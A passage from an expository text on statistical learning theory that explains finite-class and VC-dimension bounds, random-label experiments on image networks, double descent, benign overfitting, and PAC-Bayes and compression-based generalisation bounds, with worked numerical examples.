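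PAC learnability follows. Let $\hat f$ have the lowest empirical risk $R_S$ in the class and $f^*$ the lowest risk $R$. Then $R(\hat f) \le R_S(\hat f) + \varepsilon \le R_S(f^*) + \varepsilon \le R(f^*) + 2\varepsilon$, where the second inequality holds because $\hat f$ fits the sample at least as well as $f^*$.

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so very large classes are affordable. If every predictor has a description of $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ of them, and $\ln|H|$ is at most $0.69b$. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound comes to:

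| Bits to describe a predictor | Number of predictors | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 256 | $2^{256}$ | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | $2^{1000}$ | 0.19 |
| 28,800 | $2^{28800}$ | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | $2^{1000000}$ | 5.9 |

The first row gives the margin for a test on fresh data. The second row covers a papaya rectangle whose four sides are stored as 64-bit numbers. At 1,000 bits the guarantee is still useful. A predictor that errs on 3% of its training examples has a risk of at most 22%, even though the learner picked it from more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. At about 28,800 bits, or roughly three bits per training example, the bound on the gap reaches 1 and becomes uninformative, because the gap can never exceed 1. At a million bits the bound is 5.9, and bringing it back to 0.19 would take about ten million examples.

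Confidence, by contrast, is cheap. Raising it from 95% to 99.9999% in the third row only moves the limit from 0.187 to 0.188.

### Counting behaviours instead of predictors

Storing parameters as 64-bit numbers makes any class with a fixed number of parameters finite, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend this trick for rough estimates. But the estimate then depends on how the computer stores numbers. Changing from 64 bits to 32 halves $\ln|H|$, although the two sets of rectangles look nearly the same on a chart.

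The bound is loose because the union bound adds up the chances of failure as if no two predictors ever failed on the same sample. Two rectangles whose edges differ in the twelfth decimal place almost always give the same labels to the same fruit, so a sample that is misleading about one is also misleading about the other. The relevant count is the number of different ways the class can label the examples.

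In the class of half-planes, each predictor draws a straight line across the chart and labels everything on one side tasty. If three papayas lie at the corners of a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and either side can be the tasty one. The class can therefore produce all eight labellings of these three points. A class shatters a set of points when it can produce every possible labelling of them.

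No set of four points works. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can put two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other side, because the diagonals cross. (When three points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from both ends.)

The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 3 for half-planes and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Such rectangles cannot shatter five points because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the rest, so no rectangle can pick out those extreme points alone.

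The VC dimension equals the number of parameters for half-planes and rectangles, but not for every class. The predictor that answers "yes" when $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive has one parameter, $\theta$. For any number of suitably placed points and any labelling of them, some value of $\theta$ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match the labels, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

The growth function of a class gives the largest number of different labellings that it can produce on $n$ points. Up to the VC dimension $d$, this is $2^n$, every labelling there is. Beyond $d$, growth slows down sharply. A result known as Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings to

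$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i} \le \left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^d$$

where the second expression is valid once $n$ exceeds $d + 1$. It is a polynomial in $n$ instead of an exponential. On 100 points there are about $10^{30}$ conceivable labellings, and half-planes can produce at most 166,751 of them.

To use this count, the proof replaces the risk, which depends on every possible input, with the error rate on a hypothetical second sample of the same size. This works because if a predictor's empirical risk is far from its risk, it is probably also far from its error rate on the second sample. All $2n$ examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping an example in one sample with its counterpart in the other leaves the probabilities unchanged. One can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes in which sample, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far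 apart the tosses are likely to push the two error rates. The union bound now needs to cover only the different labellings of $2n$ points, and there are finitely many of these even for an infinite class. The resulting bound has a term of roughly $d \ln(2en/d)$ in place of $\ln|H|$. For half-planes and 10,000 examples, this term is about 29, compared with 133 for three 64-bit coefficients, though the other constants in the bound get somewhat worse.

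### When a class is learnable

A finite VC dimension is thus enough for uniform convergence, which is enough for PAC learning. The converse, that PAC learning requires a finite VC dimension, follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. If a class shatters some set of $2n$ inputs, it contains a perfect predictor for every labelling of that set, so the coin-tossing argument applies there and $n$ examples are not enough. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every $n$, so no sample size is enough.

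For a class of predictors with yes-or-no outputs and the 0-1 loss, the following are equivalent: the class has a finite VC dimension, it has uniform convergence, it is PAC learnable, and minimising the empirical risk is a successful way to learn it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. A similar result holds for some problems with numerical outputs, but not for every kind of learning, because a learner can solve some more general problems without uniform convergence.

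The sample size needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best predictor in the class is, up to a constant factor,

$$n \approx \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the permitted excess error $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many examples, because the number needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The class of heart-attack predictors has a VC dimension of 4 with two measurements and 10 with five, so the larger class needs up to 2.5 times as many patients for the same guarantee. If some predictor in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so learning takes far fewer examples.

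No learner can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors across all distributions. According to Sutherland, for any learner restricted to the class and any sample size $n$, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the learner's risk exceeds that of the best predictor by at least $\sqrt{d/(320n)}$. Sutherland also warns that such results tend to be extremely pessimistic, because each describes the worst distribution for that learner. A real task may need far fewer examples.

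The theory gives stronger guarantees for small classes but no basis for choosing among them. Sutherland demonstrates this by taking any class of predictors with outputs of +1 and −1 and multiplying all the outputs by one fixed function that also takes the values +1 and −1. The number of labellings that the class can produce on any set of points stays the same, and so does its VC dimension. Suppose the date is part of the input, and the fixed function is +1 before 2050 and −1 from then on. Every half-plane becomes a grue-like rule whose outputs are reversed from 2050, but the new class has the same guarantee. The two classes differ in approximation error, and judging that in advance requires knowledge of the subject, in this case papayas.

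### Fitting noise, and classes in order of size

The VC dimension depends only on the class and covers the worst possible arrangement of inputs. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs actually in the sample. Replace the true labels with coin tosses $\sigma_i$, each +1 or −1, and find the predictor in the class that agrees with them best. The complexity is the average result over all coin tosses:

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \left[ \max_{f \in H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i) \right]$$

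For a single predictor it is 0, since agreements and disagreements with random labels balance out on average. For a class that can match every set of random labels it is 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le R_S(f) + \mathfrak{R}_S(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A good fit to the true labels is therefore evidence of a real pattern only to the extent that the class could not have fitted random labels equally well. A bound based on how well the class fits random labels can be much tighter than the VC-dimension bound if the inputs in the sample are easy, for instance because they lie in a few tight clusters.

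It is hard to choose a single class in advance without knowing how complicated the true pattern is. Structural risk minimisation lets the learner start with a series of classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$ of growing size, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2 and so on. Classifiers based on the sign of a polynomial of degree $k$ in one variable have a VC dimension of $k+1$. All polynomials together have an infinite VC dimension, so the combined class is not PAC learnable.

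The method gives each class a weight $w_k$, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allows class $H_k$ a share $w_k\delta$ of the permitted chance of failure. For finite classes, the limit on the gap in $H_k$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H_k| + \ln(1/w_k) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The learner then returns the predictor with the lowest sum of empirical risk and this limit. It accepts a higher degree only if the fit improves by more than the allowance for error grows. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the tenth class's weight adds only about 7 to the numerator. If each class contains a single predictor, its weight can be based on the length of the predictor's description.

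This flexibility makes the guarantee weaker than PAC learning's. The number of examples needed to compete with a given polynomial depends on its degree, so nobody can specify a sufficient sample size in advance. The weights are also an assumption. A learner that gave the grue-like rules the most weight and the ordinary ones the least would have an equally valid bound but would do badly on most real tasks.

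### Why counting parameters fails for large networks

A fairly small image classifier might have a million weights of 32 bits each, or 32 million bits in total, and 50,000 training images. For this classifier, the finite-class bound limits the gap between training error and error on new images to 1,490 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 10 points would take about 1.1 billion images. Yet networks of about this size, trained on the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, misclassify fewer than 10% of new images from the same source.

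Switching to the VC dimension doesn't help, because for the usual kinds of network it grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Rademacher complexity doesn't help either, because image networks of ordinary size can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, which puts the complexity at or near its maximum of 1. Zhao (2026) writes more generally in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

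A vacuous bound has to hold for the worst predictor in the class, which includes networks that behave like lookup tables, so it does not mean that the trained network will do badly. But a better proof of the same kind cannot lower the bound. If the class shatters a set of $2n$ inputs, then by the no-free-lunch argument, for every learner there is a distribution on which its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some network in the class is perfect. A useful guarantee for a large network therefore has to assume something about the distribution or account for which of the many networks that fit the data the training procedure tends to return.

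## Which of the many fitting predictors training returns

A class of large networks contains both good predictors and networks that act like lookup tables, and either kind can fit the same training set perfectly. A 2016 experiment showed that the size of the class cannot explain why training usually returns a good predictor.

### The same networks on true and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The results below are without regularisation, which is any technique added to training to discourage complicated fits.

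| Network | Weights | Labels | Right on training images | Right on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | true | 100% | 86% |
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | random | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | true | 100% | 76% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | random | 99.8% | 10% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | true | 100% | 52% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | random | 100% | 10% |

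The networks memorised essentially all of the random CIFAR-10 labels, but on new images they did no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Fitting the random labels took only a small factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks must have learned whatever pattern remained while memorising the rest.

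Any bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the confidence level has the same value for true and random labels. On random labels the gap is 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be about that large, which makes it useless for the true labels, where Inception's gap is 14 points. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case, have the same problem because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels either.

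Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that training must be able to reach more than a small part of the class, because a small reachable class could not have fitted the random labels. Regularisation doesn't explain why training returns a predictor that generalises, since Inception generalised without it. Turning regularisation off lowered its score on new CIFAR-10 images from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet the score fell further, from 78% to 60%, still far above the 0.1% that guessing gets.

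### Keeping only the predictors that training returns

The labels affect which predictors training returns, so a theorist could look for uniform convergence over only the predictors that training returns on samples from one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a case in which even this approach fails.

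Their predictor is linear: it multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. A few coordinates carry a signal that points one way when the label $y$ is +1 and the opposite way when it is −1. The others, far more numerous than the training examples, are pure noise. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds $y$ times the input for each example. With the scales that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the total then comes to roughly:

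- $4y + 32y = 36y$ on a training input, because the weights contain that input's own noise
- $4y$ on a new input, whose noise is almost perpendicular to all the noise in the weights
- $4y - 32y = -28y$ on a training input with the sign of its noise reversed

The predictor is therefore right on nearly all new inputs, but it is wrong on every example in the reversed training set. Because the noise is symmetric, that set was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every predictor. If that share is at most a quarter, some sample and its reversed version both remain. The predictor trained on the first has a risk near zero but an empirical risk of 100% on the second, so the bound is close to 100 percentage points even though every predictor in the reduced class predicts new inputs well.

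Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar when they trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it got all of them wrong. They also found that on handwritten digits, with one example per training step, test error fell as the training set grew, while two published generalisation bounds increased.

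The result covers only bounds that restrict the gap in both directions, as nearly all existing ones do, and only training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

### What gradient descent adds to the data

If many predictors fit, the training procedure has to pick one, whether or not anybody designed it to have a preference. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. (Networks mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples.)

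A simple case has two weights and one training example, the input $(1, 1)$ with the label 2. The predictor is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so it fits whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Both coordinates of the input are 1, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the weights stay equal and end at $(1, 1)$. The weights $(2, 0)$ also fit the example, but on the new input $(1, -1)$ they predict 2, while the weights $(1, 1)$ predict 0. The training example gives no reason to prefer either prediction. Training would have ended at $(2, 0)$ if the weights had started at $(1, -1)$.

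With more examples, each step still adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so training that starts from zero ends at such a combination. Only one such combination fits all the labels. Every other solution equals this one plus a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. Adding that vector changes no training prediction and, by Pythagoras, makes the weight vector longer. Gradient descent therefore returns the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 2 for $(1, 1)$ and 4 for $(2, 0)$.

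This preference for small norms can work well. Zhang and colleagues used a linear method with a very large set of features to compute the minimum-norm fit for handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.2% of new digits. Adding regularisation didn't help. But a smaller norm doesn't reliably mean a better predictor. When they passed the images through a standard filter first, the solution's norm rose from about 220 to 390, yet the error fell to 0.6%.

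### Double descent

Textbooks traditionally drew test error against class size as a U-shaped curve, because a larger class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues continued the curve past the interpolation threshold, where the class is just large enough to fit the training set exactly. Test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and reported it for neural networks, decision trees and combinations of predictors.

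Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are $n$ examples and $d$ features, the features are independent with a standard normal distribution, and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected extra squared error that comes from fitting the noise is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1} \;\;\text{for } d < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1} \;\;\text{for } d > n+1$$

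where the second formula is for the minimum-norm fit. With 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Features | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When there are about as many features as examples, very few predictors fit every noisy label, and those that do usually have very large weights. With 1,000 features, a huge number of predictors fit the same labels, and the minimum-norm one has small weights.

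If all the features matter equally, the minimum-norm fit also shrinks the true pattern, an effect the table leaves out. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, it keeps on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weights. The second descent therefore leads to a better predictor only if the larger class contains better fits and training tends to return them.

The formula also implies that more data can hurt. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the extra error from 1 to 10, because it moves the problem closer to the threshold. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported cases of this in modern networks. They also found that test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, and that noisy labels make the peak more pronounced. Some of the evidence is disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2023 work by Alicia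 Curth and colleagues, who recovered the ordinary U-shape by measuring the size of several non-neural methods differently, but this criticism does not address deep networks.

### When fitting noise does little harm

An interpolating predictor fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. If the best possible predictor errs on 10% of cases, an interpolating predictor has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of at least 10%, so the gap between the two is at least 10 points however much data there is. No bound on this gap can show that such a predictor is good. Its risk may still be close to the best attainable, a case researchers call benign overfitting.

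Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020). In a simplified version of their setting, inputs vary strongly in $k$ directions and weakly, by equal amounts, in $N$ others. The extra error that noise causes in the minimum-norm fit is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{N}\right)$$

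Fitting noise is nearly harmless if the examples far outnumber the strong directions and the weak directions far outnumber the examples. With 10 strong directions, 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, the expression comes to 2% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 weak directions, it comes to 51%. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with $n$ times the variance of a strong one, or the fit will shrink the true pattern.

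Real inputs don't divide so neatly into strong and weak directions. The full theorem sorts the variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ and replaces $N$ by an effective number of weak directions,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

which equals $N$ if all the weak variances are the same and is close to 1 if one of them dominates.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, each training input has its own noise, almost perpendicular to the noise in every other input. The predictor can therefore store an arbitrary label in that direction, and a new input will rarely activate it. In a 2021 review, Bartlett and colleagues described the resulting predictor as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky one that memorises. The proofs mostly concern linear models and close relatives, and it is unclear how closely ordinary networks meet the conditions.

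### When memorising helps

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorising can be necessary to achieve the lowest possible risk. His argument applies to data with a long tail, where many kinds of case are individually rare but common in total.

Suppose half the papayas in a market belong to 5,000 rare varieties, each of which makes up one papaya in 10,000. One variety's taste doesn't help to predict another's. In a sample of 10,000 papayas, about 37% of the rare varieties will appear exactly once, and those varieties will make up 18% of future papayas. A learner that treats a single example as possible noise has to guess the taste of those papayas and gets half of them wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its risk. A learner that memorises each single example and recognises the variety later is wrong only if the recorded label was wrong. If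 10% of labels are wrong, this adds less than 2 percentage points.

The learner can't tell from one example whether it has met a rare variety or a freak that will never recur. Memorising a freak does almost no harm, so the learner does best to memorise both. The gain depends on how much of the market rare varieties make up. If rare varieties of the same frequency made up only 1%, memorising them would save about 0.15 points.

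Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later looked for this effect in standard image collections. They found test images that a network classified correctly largely because one similar-looking image was in the training set. Unlike the lookup table's memorising, this kind carries over to similar inputs.

### The optimiser or the architecture

In the linear case, the preference for one fit over another comes from gradient descent. For some networks and losses, theorists have also proved that gradient methods favour small weights or a wide margin between classes. But Madhow and Wang (2026) note in *Deep lifts* that networks generalise well with many optimisers and losses. This suggests that the cause may lie in the architecture.

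Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis tested that idea in 2018 by setting the weights of small networks at random, without training them. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were $2^{128}$ possible functions from inputs to outputs. Some functions came up over and over, which would practically never happen if all were equally likely, and these were simple ones with short descriptions. Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Valle-Pérez and Louis, then looked at each function that fits a training set. They compared the probability that stochastic gradient descent returns it with the probability that random weights produce it, given that those weights fit the training set. The two were strongly correlated. On this account, gradient descent mostly finds functions that a very large share of the possible weights produce.

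The most direct test is to draw random weights, without gradient descent, until a set fits the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the resulting networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. The number of draws needed grows so fast with the number of examples that they could use only tiny training sets. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein repeated the comparison in 2024, with more mixed results. Making networks wider improved those trained by gradient descent but not the randomly drawn ones, so that benefit seems to come from gradient descent. Making networks deeper hurt both kinds similarly.

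Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) use a counting argument to explain why weights chosen at random from those that fit the training data can generalise well. Suppose a share $p$ of all weight settings computes the true function.

1. A setting with a risk above $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
2. The share of all settings that fit the sample but have a risk above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ on average.
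3. The settings that compute the true function always fit, and their share is $p$.
4. A randomly chosen fit therefore has a risk above $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$, which is small once $n$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$.

The share $p$ is much larger than one might expect from the number of weights. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, each with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and every weight has 16 possible values, including zero. Suppose also that five units are enough to compute the true function. Setting the outgoing weights of the other 995 to zero switches those units off, so their incoming weights can take any values. Only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights then need particular values, so $p$ is at least $16^{-1500}$. With 50,000 examples, a random fit has a risk of at most 8.3% with 95% probability. Counting all 101,000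 weights would give a limit of 560%.

Madhow and Wang extend this argument to deep networks with continuous weights, where the proof has to allow for small errors because a unit has zero probability of being switched off exactly. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the true function, a randomly drawn network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the data has a risk of order $wdWD/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also allow corrupted labels, but when a fixed share of labels is corrupt, the bound on the risk grows in proportion to that share times $W$, so it becomes vacuous for wide networks unless very few labels are wrong. The theorem assumes that a small network explains the data, and it applies to a procedure nobody could run at full size.

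### Following the training process

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, track how each training step moves the network's outputs on all the training examples together. Some combinations of outputs do not move, because no small change in the weights affects them. Litman and Guo call these the reservoir and prove that error left there cannot influence any test prediction. Noise can do harm only in the remaining combinations, the signal channel. There, a real pattern pushes the outputs the same way from batch to batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time, while random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time. A network that fits noisy labels exactly has no error left in the reservoir, so the account of why it generalises depends on this difference in growth rates.

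For squared loss, they also prove that the movement of the test outputs is a linear function of the movement of the training outputs. In an experiment, the test movement calculated this way had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual movement and a relative error of 16.5%. But calculating the function requires a record of how the network responded to the test inputs throughout training, so it can help explain a finished run but can't forecast one from the data and settings alone.

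In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a mature theory to resemble physics, accurately predicting average behaviour instead of giving guarantees for the worst case. They point to simplified networks that can be solved exactly and to simple empirical laws for quantities such as test performance. They set out a research programme and describe current understanding as primitive.

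### Whether simplicity is an explanation

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of these effects needs a new theory. To reproduce them, he says, a learner needs a flexible class of predictors, a loss that is low only for a close fit, and a preference for simpler solutions among those that fit. Older methods have all three, and in 2020 he and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a classical method that favours smooth functions. Wilson also points to bounds that resemble structural risk minimisation, with weights based on description length. The bounds can be small even for an enormous class if the trained predictor has a short description.

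The Gaussian-process result is good evidence that fitting random labels while generalising from true ones is not unique to neural networks. Whether simplicity explains good performance is a separate question. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the size of a class of predictors, and say they know of no comparable theorem linking a single predictor's simplicity to low risk. Bounds based on description length don't establish this link, because they are small only if the data suit the chosen code.

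Even the minimum-norm rule depends on such a choice. In the example with two weights, suppose someone records the second measurement in units ten times smaller, so that the training input $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 10)$. The minimum-norm fit is now $(2/101, 20/101)$. It predicts −1.96 instead of 0 for the new input that was $(1, -1)$ and is now $(1, -10)$. Both fits match the training example perfectly, and neither choice of units is simpler.

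Madhow and Wang's theorem connects low risk to the simplicity of the true function, which they assume a small network can compute. On this account, networks do well because the data have the kind of patterns that networks favour. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for this match. The world itself may be simple in the relevant sense, or people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns. They also consider that the match may hold only in particular fields, and cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that networks built from the standard kind of unit are close to the best choice for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

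## Bounds computed for the predictor actually found

A bound can depend on the predictor that training returned instead of the worst one in the class. A network with a short description then gets a tighter bound than one that amounts to a lookup table. Structural risk minimisation already gives different bounds to different classes of predictors. Extending this to single predictors gives the description-length bound, or Occam bound, named after William of Ockham, who preferred simple explanations.

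### A weight for every predictor

Before anyone looks at the data, give each predictor $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with weights that add up to at most 1. These weights form the prior. The proof for finite classes then needs only one change: each predictor gets a share $P(h)\delta$ of the permitted chance of failure, instead of an equal share. Setting the one-sided Hoeffding limit $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $P(h)\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin for $h$. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every predictor satisfies

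$$R(h) \le R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Equal weights of $1/|H|$ give the $\ln|H|$ term in the finite-class bound. Unequal weights lower the limit for some predictors and raise it for others, and they can also be used with an infinite class.

In practice the weights often come from a file format. If no file in the format is the beginning of another, and the file for $h$ is $b$ bits long, the weights $2^{-b}$ sum to at most 1, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $0.69b$. With 10,000 examples, a network that occupies a million bits but compresses to 1,000 therefore gets a limit of 19 percentage points, about the same as a predictor from a class of 1,000-bit predictors.

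This bound can be lower for networks trained on true labels than for networks trained on random ones. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels from a network that reproduces them, so a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels of ten kinds almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits to describe. The bound on its gap is then about 107 points, which is consistent with the real gap of 90. A network trained on true labels may compress much further. But the small Inception network from the random-label experiment, which has 1.6 million weights, would have to compress to about 2,800 bits for the bound to match its real gap of 14 points.

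A prior can also come from a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) studied prompts that make a fixed language model classify comments as hate speech or not. Each prompt is a predictor, weighted by the probability that a language model gives to its wording. "Is this hate speech?" had a probability of about 1 in 36 million, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ was 17.4. Its error on 160 labelled comments was 13%, and a close relative of the Occam bound limited its risk to 47%. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, with a training error of 9% and a $\ln(1/P(h))$ of 83. Its bound, recalculated for 160 comments, was 95%. On new comments the short prompt had the lower error, 11% against 14%. A limit of 47% is hardly better than guessing, but 160 examples are very few for a search over all possible prompts.

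### A distribution over predictors

A trained network rarely needs all its weights to be exact. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this by covering a whole distribution $Q$ over predictors, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. The prior $P$ must still be fixed in advance. As Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the theorem for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $Q$ satisfies

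$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the data have moved $Q$ away from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ equals $P$, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on predictors to which $P$ gave little weight. If $Q$ puts all its weight on a single predictor $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the result is the Occam bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

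Suppose a network has 100 weights with 16 possible values each, all equally likely under the prior. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one exact network, its divergence from the prior is $100 \ln 16$, or 277. If each weight could take any of eight values without harming the predictions, $Q$ could spread evenly over all those settings, and the divergence would be $100 \ln 2$, or 69. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the smaller divergence lowers the limit on the gap from 12 percentage points to 6.

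For continuous weights, a common choice is to make both distributions Gaussian. If $P$ has its centre at the weights $w_0$, $Q$ has its centre at $w$, and both have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w - w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

More noise lowers the divergence but usually raises the training error, so the best bound comes from a noise level that balances the two. The guarantee applies to a randomised predictor that draws new weights from $Q$ for every input, and not directly to the single network at the centre of $Q$, which people usually want to use.

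### Sensitivity to single examples

Bounds based on algorithmic stability need no prior. A learner is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than $\beta$. Averaged over samples, the generalisation gap equals the increase in loss on a training example when another example replaces it in training, because all the examples are drawn from the same distribution. The average gap is therefore at most $\beta$.

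For the lookup table, $\beta$ is 1, because removing a tasty papaya from the table makes its answer for that papaya wrong. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed this approach in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Yoram Singer applied it to stochastic gradient descent in 2015. Uniform stability cannot explain the random-label results. A newer method measures how much a particular network's predictions change when part of the data is missing.

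### From vacuous to informative bounds

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed an informative PAC-Bayes bound for a network that classified handwritten digits and had far more weights than training examples. They added random noise to the weights and adjusted the noise to make the bound as low as possible.

Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to compute bounds for trained networks in 2019. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues went further in 2022 by training a network only along a limited number of random directions in the space of weights, rounding its position along each direction to one of a few values, and compressing the resulting list. A short program can regenerate the random directions, so the list accounts for most of the network's description. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues returned to noisy weights in 2021 and trained networks to make the bound itself low.

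Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, compare these results with Bazinet and colleagues' and their own:

| Work | Images | Test error | Bound on risk | Predictor the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | digits | about 2.5% | about 17% | network with noisy weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | digits | about 1% | about 46% | compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues | digits | about 1% | 11.6% | compressed network |
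| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | digits | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | network with noisy weights |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | not given | about 58% | compressed network |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | ordinary trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | ordinary trained network |

Part of the improvement comes from using some of the data to choose the prior and computing the bound on the rest. This is legitimate, but it makes the bound similar to an ordinary held-out test. In one experiment, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images and made it the centre of the prior. Training on the remaining images then moved the distribution by a divergence of only 1.6. The bound was 14.0% for a noisy network with a test error of 11.3%, but nearly all the learning had happened while choosing the prior,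 so the remaining images served mainly to check the result.

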